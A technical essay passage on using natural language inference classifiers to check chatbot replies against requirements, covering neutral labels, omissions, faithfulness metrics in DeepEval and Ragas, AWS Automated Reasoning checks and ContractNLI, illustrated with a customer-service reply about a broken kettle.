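| silence on a prohibition | R3: the reply does not mention compensation | yes |
| untriggered condition | R4: no safety line number, and the customer reported no injury | yes |
| vague wording | R3: "We'll make this right for you" | depends on what the shop counts as a promise of compensation |
| model uncertainty | R2: "Ring 555-0142 and ask for Sam", which the classifier fails to recognise as a way to reach a person | yes |

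An NLI model gives a partly fulfilled requirement the same neutral label as one that is ignored entirely, although a reader would see partial fulfilment as the lesser violation. Suppose a reply must include a phone number and opening hours but gives only the hours. The reply entails one half of the requirement and leaves the other half open, so the requirement as a whole is neither entailed nor contradicted. Similarly, if a checker tests a bank's ten required disclosures as a single statement, it can't distinguish a chatbot that makes nine of them from one that makes none.

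With R4, the correct verdict can change while the label stays the same. Suppose a second customer writes that the kettle has burned their hand, and the assistant sends the same reply. The assistant has now broken R4. But a checker given only the reply can't tell whether R4's condition applies. Its premise and hypothesis are the same as before, so it must return the same label.

*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) distinguishes true neutrals, where a reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, from conflicting neutrals, where the reader finds strong reasons for both. Its example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI pair about two people embracing, where the label depends on whether they face each other or one hugs the other from behind. The vague promise, "We'll make this right for you," differs from silence because it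 is similar to a conflicting neutral. One reader takes it as an offer of money and another as a polite way of confirming the refund. Someone at the shop has to decide what R3 means before anyone can say whether the reply breaks it.

Classifiers are trained on few of the clearest of these cases. Annotators disagreed so much about the embracing pair that no label won a majority, and Bowman and colleagues left such pairs, about 2% of those checked by several people, out of training and testing. Nighojkar and colleagues added a fourth label to SNLI and MNLI in several ways and trained five classifiers on each version. The classifiers did worst when the fourth label covered every pair with low agreement. They did better when it separated neutral pairs with high agreement from those with low agreement. This suggests a classifier could learn to distinguish two kinds of neutral, but low agreement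 is only a rough sign of conflicting reasons because careless annotators also produce it.

A neutral label can mean that the classifier is uncertain, which doesn't show whether the output meets the requirement. An NLI classifier produces a probability for each label, and developers usually keep only the most probable one. A pair with probabilities of 0.33 for entailment, 0.36 for neutral and 0.31 for contradiction therefore gets the same label as a pair with 0.98 for neutral. The 0.98 is a strong sign that the text leaves the question open, but the nearly equal probabilities are evidence of very little, and the reply may well contain what the shop requires.

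A developer can also get "neutral" by forgetting to turn the requirement into a statement, because a command can neither entail nor contradict anything. But classifiers don't learn this from MNLI. Gubelmann and colleagues found that 153 of 1,000 randomly chosen MNLI premises were commands, questions or fragments too incomplete to be true or false. They then took 406 premises of this kind, each with its three crowd-written hypotheses, for a total of 1,218 pairs that should all be neutral. Classifiers trained on MNLI labeled only about 32% of them correctly.

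That score is close to chance, but the classifiers may not have been guessing. The workers had written a third of the hypotheses as neutral, so a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would also score about a third. With extra training on suitable examples, the best classifier reached 89%. In these tests the command was always the premise, as a raw requirement is when a developer uses the requirement-to-output direction. Without the extra training, a label of entailment or contradiction in that direction may only reflect similar wording in the command and the reply.

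### Why classifiers label some omissions as contradictions

A reply that leaves out a phone number is neutral toward R2 under the formal definition. A trained classifier may still return "contradiction", because in many of the labelled examples it learned from, things the premise doesn't mention count as ruled out.

SNLI assumes that both sentences of a pair describe the same scene. Without this assumption, Bowman and colleagues explain, annotators would find contradictions only between sweeping universal claims. But if annotators assumed that any two sentences described the same event, they would label unrelated sentences as contradictions. For example, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because a single event can't be both an appointment and a lunch.

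Tying each pair to one photo limits such results. Given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could assume the dog is the most prominent thing in the photo and probably the only dog. A false caption about "the dog" would then refer to that dog.

But the assumption also produces contradiction labels for sentences that could easily both be true. One SNLI premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and its hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction. Both things could be happening at once in different places, but the sentences could hardly describe the same photo. Every annotator also chose contradiction for a pair whose premise describes a smiling man holding a small child and whose hypothesis is "A man is hugging his dog". The caption doesn't mention a dog or rule one out.

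Blanck and colleagues describe this as an implicit closed-world assumption, in which a caption is thorough enough that anything it omits is absent from the scene. They leave the size of the effect for future work. If they are right, a classifier trained on SNLI has learned to assume completeness without learning where that assumption is reasonable. It might treat a phone number missing from a reply the same way it treats a dog missing from a caption.

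De Marneffe and colleagues also assumed that matching descriptions refer to the same thing unless something suggests otherwise, so their system needed a way to exclude unrelated pairs. In one example, the text gives a diameter of about 25 miles for Pluto's moon, and the hypothesis gives 5,100 kilometres for the moon Titan. A system that compares the numbers will find a contradiction unless it first identifies these as different moons. They added a step that discards pairs about different events. On one development set, this raised precision, the share of flagged pairs that were contradictions, from 55.1% to 61.9%. The share of all contradictions that the system found fell slightly, from 32.9% to 31.7%. An ordinary NLI classifier has no such step and has to learn the distinction from its training pairs.

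A published example shows how confidently a classifier can label an omission a contradiction. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, use an NLI classifier to check whether a generated sentence covers the facts it should. The facts are that a place called Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The sentence is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." It never calls Blue Spice a pub, so it should be neutral toward "Blue Spice is a pub." The classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI, gave these probabilities:

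| Label for "Blue Spice is a pub" | Probability |
|---|---|
| contradiction | 0.87 |
| neutral | 0.09 |
| entailment | 0.04 |

The shared-scene assumption may explain the result, since the classifier could have treated a pub and a place for children as rival descriptions of the same place. But MNLI's annotators could also use their knowledge of the world, and many people think of pubs as places for adults. If the classifier learned that association, it was responding to the mention of children, not to the missing fact. When Dušek and Kasner used the two facts as the premise and the sentence about children as the hypothesis, contradiction again scored highest, at 0.72. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because both pairs mention the pub and the children. A better test would remove only the mention of children from the sentence.

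Whatever the cause, a check that flags contradictions would have caught this omission. A shop that relied on such errors would also get false alarms, because the classifier can make the same error on replies that are right to stay silent. The risk is greater for prohibitions such as R3, which contains a negation in statement form, "The reply does not promise compensation". Williams and colleagues report that 48% of the MNLI development pairs containing a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of pairs overall. A classifier that has learned this pattern from its training data may favor the contradiction label for R3 even when the reply says nothing about compensation.

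### How reliably people and models recognise neutral pairs

Annotators agree less about neutral than about the other labels. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. All five annotators chose the same label for only 58.3% of the SNLI pairs that several people checked, and Williams and colleagues report 58.2% for MNLI.

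Specialists with more detailed guidelines have agreed more closely. The two annotators behind *Not another Negation Benchmark* used explicit tests, such as checking whether a speaker could assert the premise and deny the hypothesis without absurdity. Before discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. De Marneffe and colleagues compared their contradiction labels for one dataset with those of NIST, the US standards agency, and got 0.81. These projects used different sentences from SNLI, so the higher agreement can't be attributed entirely to the guidelines, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the task's loose definition of neutral.

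Language models have had similar trouble with closely related statements. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that most of the models tested labelled over 90% of contradictory mathematical pairs correctly, but often mistook neutral pairs for entailments or contradictions. Llama-3 got only 48% of the neutral pairs right and labelled as many as 35% of them contradictions. A checker with that error rate on requirements would flag about a third of the cases where a reply leaves something open, whether the shop had required the missing content or banned it.

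Contradiction is sometimes harder to label than neutral, though. In Keinan and Tsarfaty's Hebrew test, it gave both people and models the most trouble. The same was true in the largest of these tests on requirement texts, reported in Volkenandt and Rumpe's *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* (2026).

The researchers began with 2,497 real German-language requirements from nine documents about car components. For each requirement, GPT-4o wrote two contradictory versions. For example, a demand that a part work at a minimum oil temperature of −35 °C might be changed to −25 °C. The researchers then used a language model to reword the originals and the contradictions so matching pairs would not look too much alike. After removing duplicates and some texts blocked by a content filter, they had 7,209 pairs for each label, or 21,627 in total. They used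 20,000 pairs for testing and the rest for improving their prompts.

The table shows the scores of two classifiers and two language models given simple prompts. F1 combines the share of a label's pairs that a model finds with the share of its answers for that label that are correct.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1, contradiction | F1, entailment | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 81.0 | 73.9 | 87.4 | 80.8 |
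| RoBERTa classifier | 84.0 | 79.2 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.1 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.6 |

Volkenandt and Rumpe also report how well each model separates neutral pairs from the other two labels combined. Together with the scores above, this implies that the RoBERTa classifier mislabelled about a fifth of the neutral pairs. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, did much better. Rewording made the task harder for every model. Error rates were 39.5% to 75% higher on pairs that had been reworded three or more times than on the others.

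Volkenandt and Rumpe made the neutral pairs in this test by pairing unrelated requirements at random, so one sentence might concern oil temperature and the other a warning light. A model can recognise most such pairs by their different subjects. The kettle reply and R2, however, concern the same shop, customer and conversation, and the hard part is noticing that one detail is missing. The test also compares requirements with one another, not with outputs. The score of 97.6 for neutral is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would recognise an omission.

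In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) took claims that three classifiers had all judged correctly from the supplied evidence, deleted a sentence or phrase from that evidence, and asked people whether enough remained to judge the claim. For example, one claim dates the discovery of uranium-235 to 2005, but the evidence gives the year as 1935. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim, so the correct answer becomes "not enough info", the fact-checking counterpart of neutral.

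The classifiers often failed to detect such gaps. In 1,000 cases where all three classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, people judged it insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 where all three classified it as insufficient, people agreed in 972. The classifiers detected the gap in 63% of cases when a date was missing, but in only 21% when an adverbial phrase was missing.

These classifiers are old, and newer models may detect missing evidence more often. Their error is the opposite of the one in the Blue Spice case, where the classifier treated a missing fact as a denial. These classifiers often kept their original verdict after the evidence for it was removed. If a classifier does this with a claim that the full text supported, it still returns "supports" when the supporting detail is missing. In a requirement check, the reply would then be labeled "entailment" for content it doesn't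 contain, and the omission would not be labeled neutral.

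## Counting neutral as a pass, a failure or a third result

Even with a perfect classifier, a developer would still have to decide what each label means for each requirement. The right verdict depends on whether the requirement is an obligation or a prohibition, and on whether it applies.

In the table below, the reply is the premise. Every hypothesis is worded as if the required or banned content is present, so R3 becomes "The reply promises compensation" rather than "The reply does not promise compensation".

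| Label | Obligation | Prohibition | Conditional obligation, condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | pass | fail | not applicable |
| neutral | fail | pass | not applicable |
| contradiction | fail | pass | not applicable |

An obligation passes only on entailment, because only that label shows that the required content is present. A prohibition in this wording fails only on entailment, because that label means the reply contains the banned content. If the condition of a conditional obligation is met, the obligation column applies.

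In each column, neutral and contradiction lead to the same verdict, so the checker only needs to determine whether the reply entails the hypothesis. Confusing neutral with contradiction is therefore harmless. The classifier that labelled a missing fact about the Blue Spice pub as a contradiction would still have given the right verdict. False entailments, however, cause the checker to miss violations of obligations and raise false alarms on prohibitions.

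The kettle reply comes out as follows.

| Requirement | Hypothesis | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | "The reply says that refunds take 14 days" | contradiction | fail |
| R2 | "The reply tells the customer how to reach a person" | neutral | fail |
| R3 | "The reply promises compensation" | neutral | pass |
| R4 | "The reply gives the safety line number" | neutral | not applicable |

R4 needs an extra test for its condition. The checker takes the customer's message as the premise and "The customer reports an injury" as the hypothesis, and R4 applies only if the label is entailment. The customer wrote only about a broken kettle, so the label is neutral and R4 does not apply.

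"Not applicable" is worth recording separately from "pass". Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers report an injury and the assistant gives the safety line number to 10 of them. If the shop counts the 980 replies to customers who reported no injury as passes, its compliance rate for R4 is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. Among the 20 customers R4 applies to, the rate is 50%.

### Using one rule for every requirement

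Many checkers treat neutral the same way for every requirement. We can see the effect on the kettle reply by rewording each requirement as a statement that is true of any compliant reply. This puts the "not" back into R3. The kettle reply then contradicts R1 and is neutral toward the other three requirements.

| Treatment of neutral | R1 (broken) | R2 (broken) | R3 (met) | R4 (met) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
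|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | flag | pass | pass | pass | 50% | 0% |
| failure | flag | flag | flag | flag | 100% | 100% |
| third result, for a person to review | flag | review | review | review | depends on the reviewer | depends on the reviewer |
| verdict table | flag | flag | pass | not applicable | 100% | 0% |

Sending every neutral result to a person avoids both missed violations and false alarms, but the person then has to settle three of the four requirements. The shop could have settled those three in advance by marking each one as an obligation, a prohibition or a conditional obligation. Human review is more useful when the marking isn't enough to decide the result, as with a vague offer such as "We'll make this right for you" or a label that the classifier scored only slightly higher than the others.

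A single rule works when a list contains only one kind of requirement. Neutral can safely count as a pass if every item is a ban, and should count as a failure if every item is a disclosure the assistant must always make.

### DeepEval and Ragas

Two widely used tools treat neutral in opposite ways. Both test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer it. Their faithfulness metrics split the answer into claims and have a judge test each claim against the passages. The passages are therefore the premise and the claims are the hypotheses, which is the requirement-to-output direction.

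According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness* documentation, the score is the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims, and a claim is truthful if it does not contradict the source. Ambiguous claims count as faithful unless the user turns on the penalize_ambiguous_claims option.

A developer found out how much this option matters when testing a system that answers questions about mobile networks. As eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, describes, the system gave a detailed technical answer, but the retrieved passages contained only tables of contents. The judge can return "yes" for a claim that agrees with the source, "no" for one that contradicts it, and "idk" (I don't know) if the source has no relevant information. It returned "idk" for all 20 claims. The two formulas then give:

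- default: (total − no) ÷ total = (20 − 0) ÷ 20 = 1.0
- with the option on: (total − no − idk) ÷ total = (20 − 0 − 20) ÷ 20 = 0.0

The tool's explanation of the perfect score was that the output "fully aligns with the retrieval context", although the source supported none of it.

DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about this. Its FAQ says that a true claim still counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't contain it, which is true with the option on but not by default. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation for a version in another programming language, is clearer. In one of its examples, the source says that a piece of software supports the JSON data format, and the output adds that it also supports XML. The verdict is "idk", which counts as faithful.

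DeepEval also has a mode in which a separate model, Jev, scores the whole output on three questions: whether the source supports every claim, whether it contradicts none of them, and how much of the output is grounded in it. The first question has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1. If Jev scored the 20 network claims correctly, the values would be 0, 1 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.25. The same answer could therefore score 1.0, 0.25 or 0.0 in DeepEval, depending on the settings.

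Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation defines the score as the number of claims that the source supports divided by the total number of claims. In its example, the source describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March. The source supports the birthplace but not the date, so the score is 0.5.

DeepEval's default would also give 0.5 here, because the wrong date contradicts the source. The tools differ when the source neither supports nor contradicts a claim, as in the invented second row below.

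| Claims in the answer | Ragas | DeepEval, default | DeepEval, option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| born in Germany; born on 20 March 1879 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| born in Germany; played the violin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A lenient pass mark can hide errors too. DeepEval's default threshold is 0.5, so the answer with the wrong birth date passes.

Other tools give neutral claims half a point or leave them out of the calculation, as Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, explains. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which the source supports three, contradicts one and leaves six open. Its score could be any of these:

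| Treatment of the six neutral claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| count as supported | (3 + 6) ÷ 10 | 0.90 |
| leave out | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| count as half | (3 + 3) ÷ 10 | 0.60 |
| count as unsupported | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.30 |

Leaving out neutral claims can produce a high score based on very few claims. If every claim is neutral, the calculation becomes 0 ÷ 0 and there is no score.

None of these settings detects omissions, because they all test only what the output claims. Suppose the shop's source text reads, "Refunds take 14 days. Customers can reach a person on 555-0142." The assistant writes that the return is free and the refund takes 14 days. The source does not mention free returns, so that claim is neutral, and the score is 1.0 if neutral claims count as faithful and 0.5 if they don't. The missing phone number affects neither score. If the assistant drops the claim about free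 returns, the score is 1.0 under both rules, even though the output still omits the phone number.

### What happens when these tools meet real outputs

Counting neutral as a pass can give a high score to a system that has no source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 250 biomedical questions with passages found by five retrieval methods, and again with no passages. DeepEval's faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with passages and 0.978 without them. Bal and Puhan call the higher score an artefact, because an answer can't contradict a source that isn't there. A separate score for how well the answers addressed the questions fell from at least 0.658 with passages to 0.287 without them. If the faithfulness metric had counted only supported claims, the score without passages should have been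 close to zero.

Counting neutral as a failure causes false alarms instead. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies how models answer questions when their source covers only part of the answer. Its author labelled 20 responses by hand and found an unsupported claim in 15 of them. Ragas gave all 20 a score below 1. If any score below 1 counts as a flag, its detection rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, and no other threshold would have separated the responses with unsupported claims from those without. The statements that Ragas counted as unsupported included advice, sums worked out from figures in the source, and "I don't have that information".

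The sample is small, but the cause is clear. A source rarely states what it leaves out, so it doesn't support an assistant's honest admission that the information is missing. Ragas measures whether a response stays within its source, which makes it a poor fit where the right response is sometimes to decline to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* does not treat this as a flaw in the metric.

The same thing can happen to fair summaries. In another of eyanpen's tests, the source described each step of a network procedure, and the answer summarized them as close cooperation among several parts of the network. The judge returned "idk" because the source did not contain that overall statement, so the summary lowers the score when the option is on. A developer can rewrite the judge's instructions to accept reasonable summaries, but this also changes what the score measures.

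In Meshkov's paper, a tool with two verdicts agreed with experts more closely than a tool with three, though this may not mean that two verdicts work better. The paper compared the tools' scores with experts' ratings of how faithful 172 news summaries from the SummEval dataset were to their articles. It measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.676 for Ragas, which uses two verdicts, and 0.395 for DeepEval, which uses three.

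But Meshkov compared whole tools. Ragas and DeepEval have different instructions for extracting and judging claims, so the gap could come from any of these differences. Meshkov also describes DeepEval's verdicts as "fully", "partially" and "not", which doesn't match the rule about contradictions in DeepEval's documentation. Meshkov's own method has five verdicts and reached 0.667, almost the same as Ragas, so having more verdicts doesn't seem to be the problem. Ragas and the five-verdict method both penalise claims that have no support in the source, and DeepEval doesn't by default, which might explain the result. Running DeepEval on the same claims with that penalty on and off would test this.

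Some researchers choose the strict rule because of how they define an error. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a hallucination as text that either conflicts with the source or can't be verified against it. Neutral has to count as a failure under that definition, so their system treats it the same as contradiction.

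An evaluation can also count neutral as a failure and still report contradictions separately. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluates 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials with a small NLI classifier. Its faithfulness score is the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5, so a clearly neutral sentence counts against the summary. The paper reports the average contradiction probability separately. When the faithfulness score is low, readers can use this second figure to check whether the classifier mostly found conflicts with the trial record or sentences that the record didn't support.

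### Amazon's SATISFIABLE result

Amazon sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a company's written policy, such as a staff handbook, and treats neutral as a separate result. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first translate the user's question and the answer into logical statements. A solver (a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together) then tests them against the policy's rules.

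One of Amazon's example rules is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about leave and the assistant says they are eligible, the result is VALID.

| Result | Meaning | Closest NLI label | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | the premises and the policy imply the claims | entailment | send the answer |
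| SATISFIABLE | the claims could be true or false, depending on further facts | neutral | add the missing condition, ask the user, or warn that the answer may be incomplete |
| INVALID | the claims are false under the policy | contradiction | do not send the answer; rewrite or block it |
| IMPOSSIBLE | the premises or the policy's rules conflict with each other | none | look for the conflict in the input or the policy |
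| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | the translating models disagree | none | clarify the policy's definitions or ask the user |

This scheme separates some situations that a classifier would put under one label. Disagreement about what a sentence means has its own result, so it isn't confused with a question the policy leaves open. Contradictory premises also have their own result, so they aren't treated as implying everything.

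A SATISFIABLE result comes with two scenarios, one in which the claims are true and one in which they are false. Suppose the employee says they work full-time but not how long they have worked there, and the assistant answers, "You are eligible for parental leave." The employee might have 18 months of service in one scenario and be eligible, and have 6 months in the other and be ineligible. AWS recommends comparing the scenarios to find the missing condition, which here is length of service. The assistant can then ask about it or add it to the answer.

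So a third result can reveal that the assistant made a claim without a necessary qualification, but not that it left out a required disclosure entirely.

SATISFIABLE can also hide a wrong answer. Suppose the employee gives their length of service as 6 months, and the assistant still answers that they are eligible. The result is SATISFIABLE, not the INVALID most people would expect, because the rule states only who is eligible, and with no other rules in the policy the claim could be true. A developer who sent every such answer with a caveat would be telling employees that they qualify for leave they can't have. The result would be INVALID if the policy also had a rule that nobody else is eligible, so here the policy's author has to write down the completeness assumption.

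An answer often contains several claims, each with its own result, and the overall result is the worst of them. From worst to best, the results are TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. If nine claims are VALID and one is SATISFIABLE, the whole answer is SATISFIABLE, and one INVALID claim would make it INVALID. This prevents many correct claims from making up for a wrong one, as they can when faithfulness scores are averaged over claims.

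VALID means that, given the policy and the premises, "it is not possible for these claims to be false", according to AWS's technical reference. But the result covers only claims that the assistant made and that the models could translate. For example, AWS warns that a student who uses a fake doctor's note to justify late homework might get a VALID result if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The tool lists the parts it couldn't translate, and developers should check that list before they rely on the result.

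That list can't include a sentence the assistant never wrote. Another of Amazon's example rules requires a co-signer for loans above 500,000. Suppose a customer asks about a loan of 600,000, and the assistant correctly states the interest rate but doesn't mention the co-signer. The answer makes no claim about co-signers for the solver to test, so the claim about the interest rate can be VALID and the omission doesn't worsen the overall result.

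Adding the obligation to the policy as a plain statement would not help, because Amazon's checks treat a rule with no "if" part as always true. If the shop entered R2 as "the customer knows how to reach a person", the solver would treat this as true in every conversation, even when the assistant gave no contact details.

### Why entailment and contradiction can seem interchangeable

However, the choice of label made little difference in an early and influential experiment. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) used NLI classifiers to find factual errors in summaries of news articles. They split the article and the summary into sentences and ran the classifier on every pair, with the article's sentence as the premise and the summary's as the hypothesis. A small trained component turned the classifier's probabilities into one score per summary.

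They then repeated the test while giving that component only some of the three labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound summaries that the system passes. Guessing would score 50%. The columns show which datasets the NLI classifier was trained on. Like MNLI, ANLI and VitaminC are collections of labelled pairs.

| Labels available | MNLI and VitaminC (best) | MNLI | ANLI |
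|---|---|---|---|
| entailment only | 74.4 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| contradiction only | 72.5 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| neutral only | 71.2 | 66.4 | 55.8 |
| entailment and contradiction | 74.0 | 73.0 | 70.2 |
| all three | 74.0 | 73.0 | 69.7 |

Entailment alone beat contradiction alone by 1.9 percentage points with the best of the three classifiers, and there was no difference with the other two. A developer could easily conclude from this that checking for contradictions is about as good as checking for entailment.

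The result makes sense given the errors the system was looking for. Laban and colleagues describe reversed negations, swapped names and invented details, all errors of commission. In the kettle case, the source gives a phone number and a refund time of 14 days, and the case shows how the two probabilities behave for different faults.

| Fault in the summary or reply | Entailment probability | Contradiction probability |
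|---|---|---|
| altered fact: "refunds take 3 days" | low | high |
| invented fact: "returns are free" | low | should be low |
| missing fact: no phone number | no sentence to test | no sentence to test |

An altered fact lowers the entailment probability and raises the contradiction probability, so either can reveal it. An invented fact should lower only the entailment probability, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Yet the contradiction probability alone still did well. The classifiers may have labelled many invented facts as contradictions, as the MNLI-trained classifier did with the missing fact about Blue Spice. The trained component could also have used small differences in the contradiction probability that a simple rule would ignore. Laban and colleagues did not test either explanation.

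The missing fact affects neither probability, so the experiment can't show how the two compare at detecting omissions. If the checker instead takes the output as the premise and the requirement as the hypothesis, only a rule that requires entailment catches missing disclosures.

### A label for "not mentioned"

Contract review is one field that has a separate label for when a document doesn't mention something, and the reader decides what the omission means. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) covers 607 non-disclosure agreements, which restrict what someone can do with confidential information. Koreeda and Manning wrote 17 statements that a lawyer might want to check in any such agreement, and labelled each statement as entailed by, contradicted by or not mentioned in each contract. The contract is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis, just as the reply is the premise and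 the requirement is the hypothesis in the kettle case.

The third label, "not mentioned", is equivalent to neutral, but its name makes it harder to mistake silence for approval. One of the statements is that the party receiving the information must destroy or return some of it when the agreement ends. A company that is about to share its secrets will want that clause, so "not mentioned" is a reason to reject the draft. Another is that the receiving party must not solicit some of the other side's representatives. If the receiving company refuses to accept such a limit, "not mentioned" is the result it wants. Users of the dataset can decide for each statement whether "not mentioned" is acceptable.

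Koreeda and Manning left out statements about whether a clause exists, such as "There exists an arbitration clause in the contract", because earlier datasets covered them. Such statements describe the text itself, so a reader with the whole contract can answer yes or no without needing a neutral label.

The best model in the 2021 paper labelled 89.2% of the pairs correctly. Its F1 score was 0.859 for entailment but only 0.405 for contradiction, which is rare in these contracts. Current language models are far more capable than the fine-tuned classifiers of 2021, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a contract checker would work now. They still show that a model can have high overall accuracy and do poorly on the one label that a contradiction check depends on.

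The verdict table gives contradiction and "not mentioned" the same verdict, so confusing the two would not change the result. But some of the errors confused contradiction with entailment, which does change it. When Koreeda and Manning removed the "not mentioned" pairs and asked a model to choose between the other two labels, its F1 score for contradiction rose only from 0.357 to 0.492.

Exceptions were particularly difficult. One contract forbids the recipient to disclose confidential information to anyone "except its employees or partners". This clause allows sharing with employees, though its opening words seem to forbid it. On the statements that such exceptions affect, Koreeda and Manning measured accuracy for whichever of entailment and contradiction was rarer. Accuracy was 77% without an exception and 40% when the exception was in the same passage as the general rule. For exceptions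 elsewhere in the contract, accuracy was 72% without the exception and 0% with it, though few pairs fell into this group. A company that bans sharing with employees might check contracts against the statement "the recipient may share information with employees". If its checker misses the exception, it will label the statement a contradiction and pass a contract that allows such sharing.

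## Which text should be the premise

The verdict table takes the output as the premise, while DeepEval and Ragas take the source as the premise and test the output's claims. For a contradiction check, this choice makes almost no difference. Two texts contradict each other when no situation makes both true, and that definition doesn't depend on their order:

M(T) ∩ M(H) = M(H) ∩ M(T) = ∅

If two texts could each be true on their own and the first contradicts the second, then the second also contradicts the first. For example, "Your refund will arrive in 3 days" contradicts "Your refund will take 14 days", and vice versa. So if a developer's contradiction check misses omissions, swapping the texts won't help.

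Entailment does depend on order. In the same notation, T entails H when:

M(T) ⊆ M(H)

"You can phone us on 555-0142" entails "You can contact us". The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the shop might have only an email address.

The classifier tested by Blanck and colleagues follows this pattern fairly well. When they swapped the sentences in contradictory pairs, it kept the contradiction label for about four in five. When they swapped 3,094 entailment pairs, it kept the entailment label for only 8.4% and labelled 89.1% neutral. It labelled the other 2.4% as contradictions, which must be mistakes if the original labels were right, because a sentence that could be true can't contradict a sentence it entails.

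### The kettle reply in both directions

When the output is the premise, the original kettle reply fails R1 because it gives the wrong refund time, and fails R2 because it doesn't entail that the customer knows how to reach a person.

In the requirement-to-output direction, the four requirements together are the premise, and each claim in the reply is a hypothesis. Suppose the checker flags every claim that the requirements don't entail.

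| Claim in the reply | Label | Flagged? | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the customer's kettle is broken | neutral | yes | no, the customer said so |
| the customer can return it free of charge | neutral | yes | no, if the shop offers this |
| the refund will arrive in 3 days | contradiction | yes | yes |

The checker raises two false alarms and never tests R2, because the reply has no sentence about reaching a person.

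The shop could remove the false alarms by adding its returns policy and the customer's message to the premise. But these additions would not reveal the missing contact details, and neither would any others. An entailment check can only flag hypotheses it is given, so the list of hypotheses has to include the required content.

The requirement-to-output direction still catches some violations. If the assistant writes "We'll send you £20 for your trouble", the claim contradicts R3, just as the wrong refund time contradicts R1.

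### Why a more specific output still complies

R2 leaves the assistant to decide how to put the customer in touch with a person. The assistant might write, "Ring 555-0142 before 6 pm and ask for Sam." R2 doesn't contain the number, the closing time or the name, so it doesn't entail this sentence. But the sentence tells the customer how to reach a person, so the reply entails what R2 requires. Most requirements work this way, because they leave details to whoever carries them out.

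Engineers who prove mathematically that software works as intended follow the same order. Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* describes systems and their properties in a single logic, so a system meets its specification if its description implies the specification.

A Microsoft Research page on TLA+, a specification language based on this logic, gives the example of a clock that displays hours, minutes and seconds. This clock should count as implementing the specification of a clock that displays hours and minutes. But a clock without seconds fails a specification that calls for them.

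The example also shows that a specification has to allow extra detail. The clock with seconds changes its display 60 times a minute, and the hours and minutes stay the same for 59 of those changes. If the specification required a new minute at every change, the more detailed clock would violate it. TLA avoids this by permitting "stuttering steps", which leave the specified values unchanged. Similarly, "the reply contains a refund time" allows the assistant to apologise as well, but "the reply consists only of a refund time" does not.

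Checking obligations in the output-to-requirement direction finds omissions, but the shop needs another check for false or unwanted additions. In classical logic, adding sentences never removes an entailment, so an assistant that pasted the shop's entire handbook into every reply would pass every obligation the handbook covers. It would also pass R1 if it wrote "Refunds take 14 days" and then "Refunds take 3 days".

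Some compliance tools use the requirement as the premise. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) check data processing agreements against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In one of their examples, the premise is that the processor must help the controller consult the supervisory authorities. The hypothesis is an agreement clause about complying with data protection law at the controller's expense "on a time and materials basis". The pair is labeled as entailment, although the requirement doesn't specify who pays.

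This dataset labels a pair as entailment when the clause belongs to the same GDPR requirement as the premise and complies with it, even if the clause doesn't follow logically from the premise. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to match clauses to requirements, so the order probably matters much less. A developer could use it to find omissions by looking for requirements that match no clause in the agreement. But the same order would be a poor choice for a classifier trained on ordinary NLI data, which should label the example neutral.

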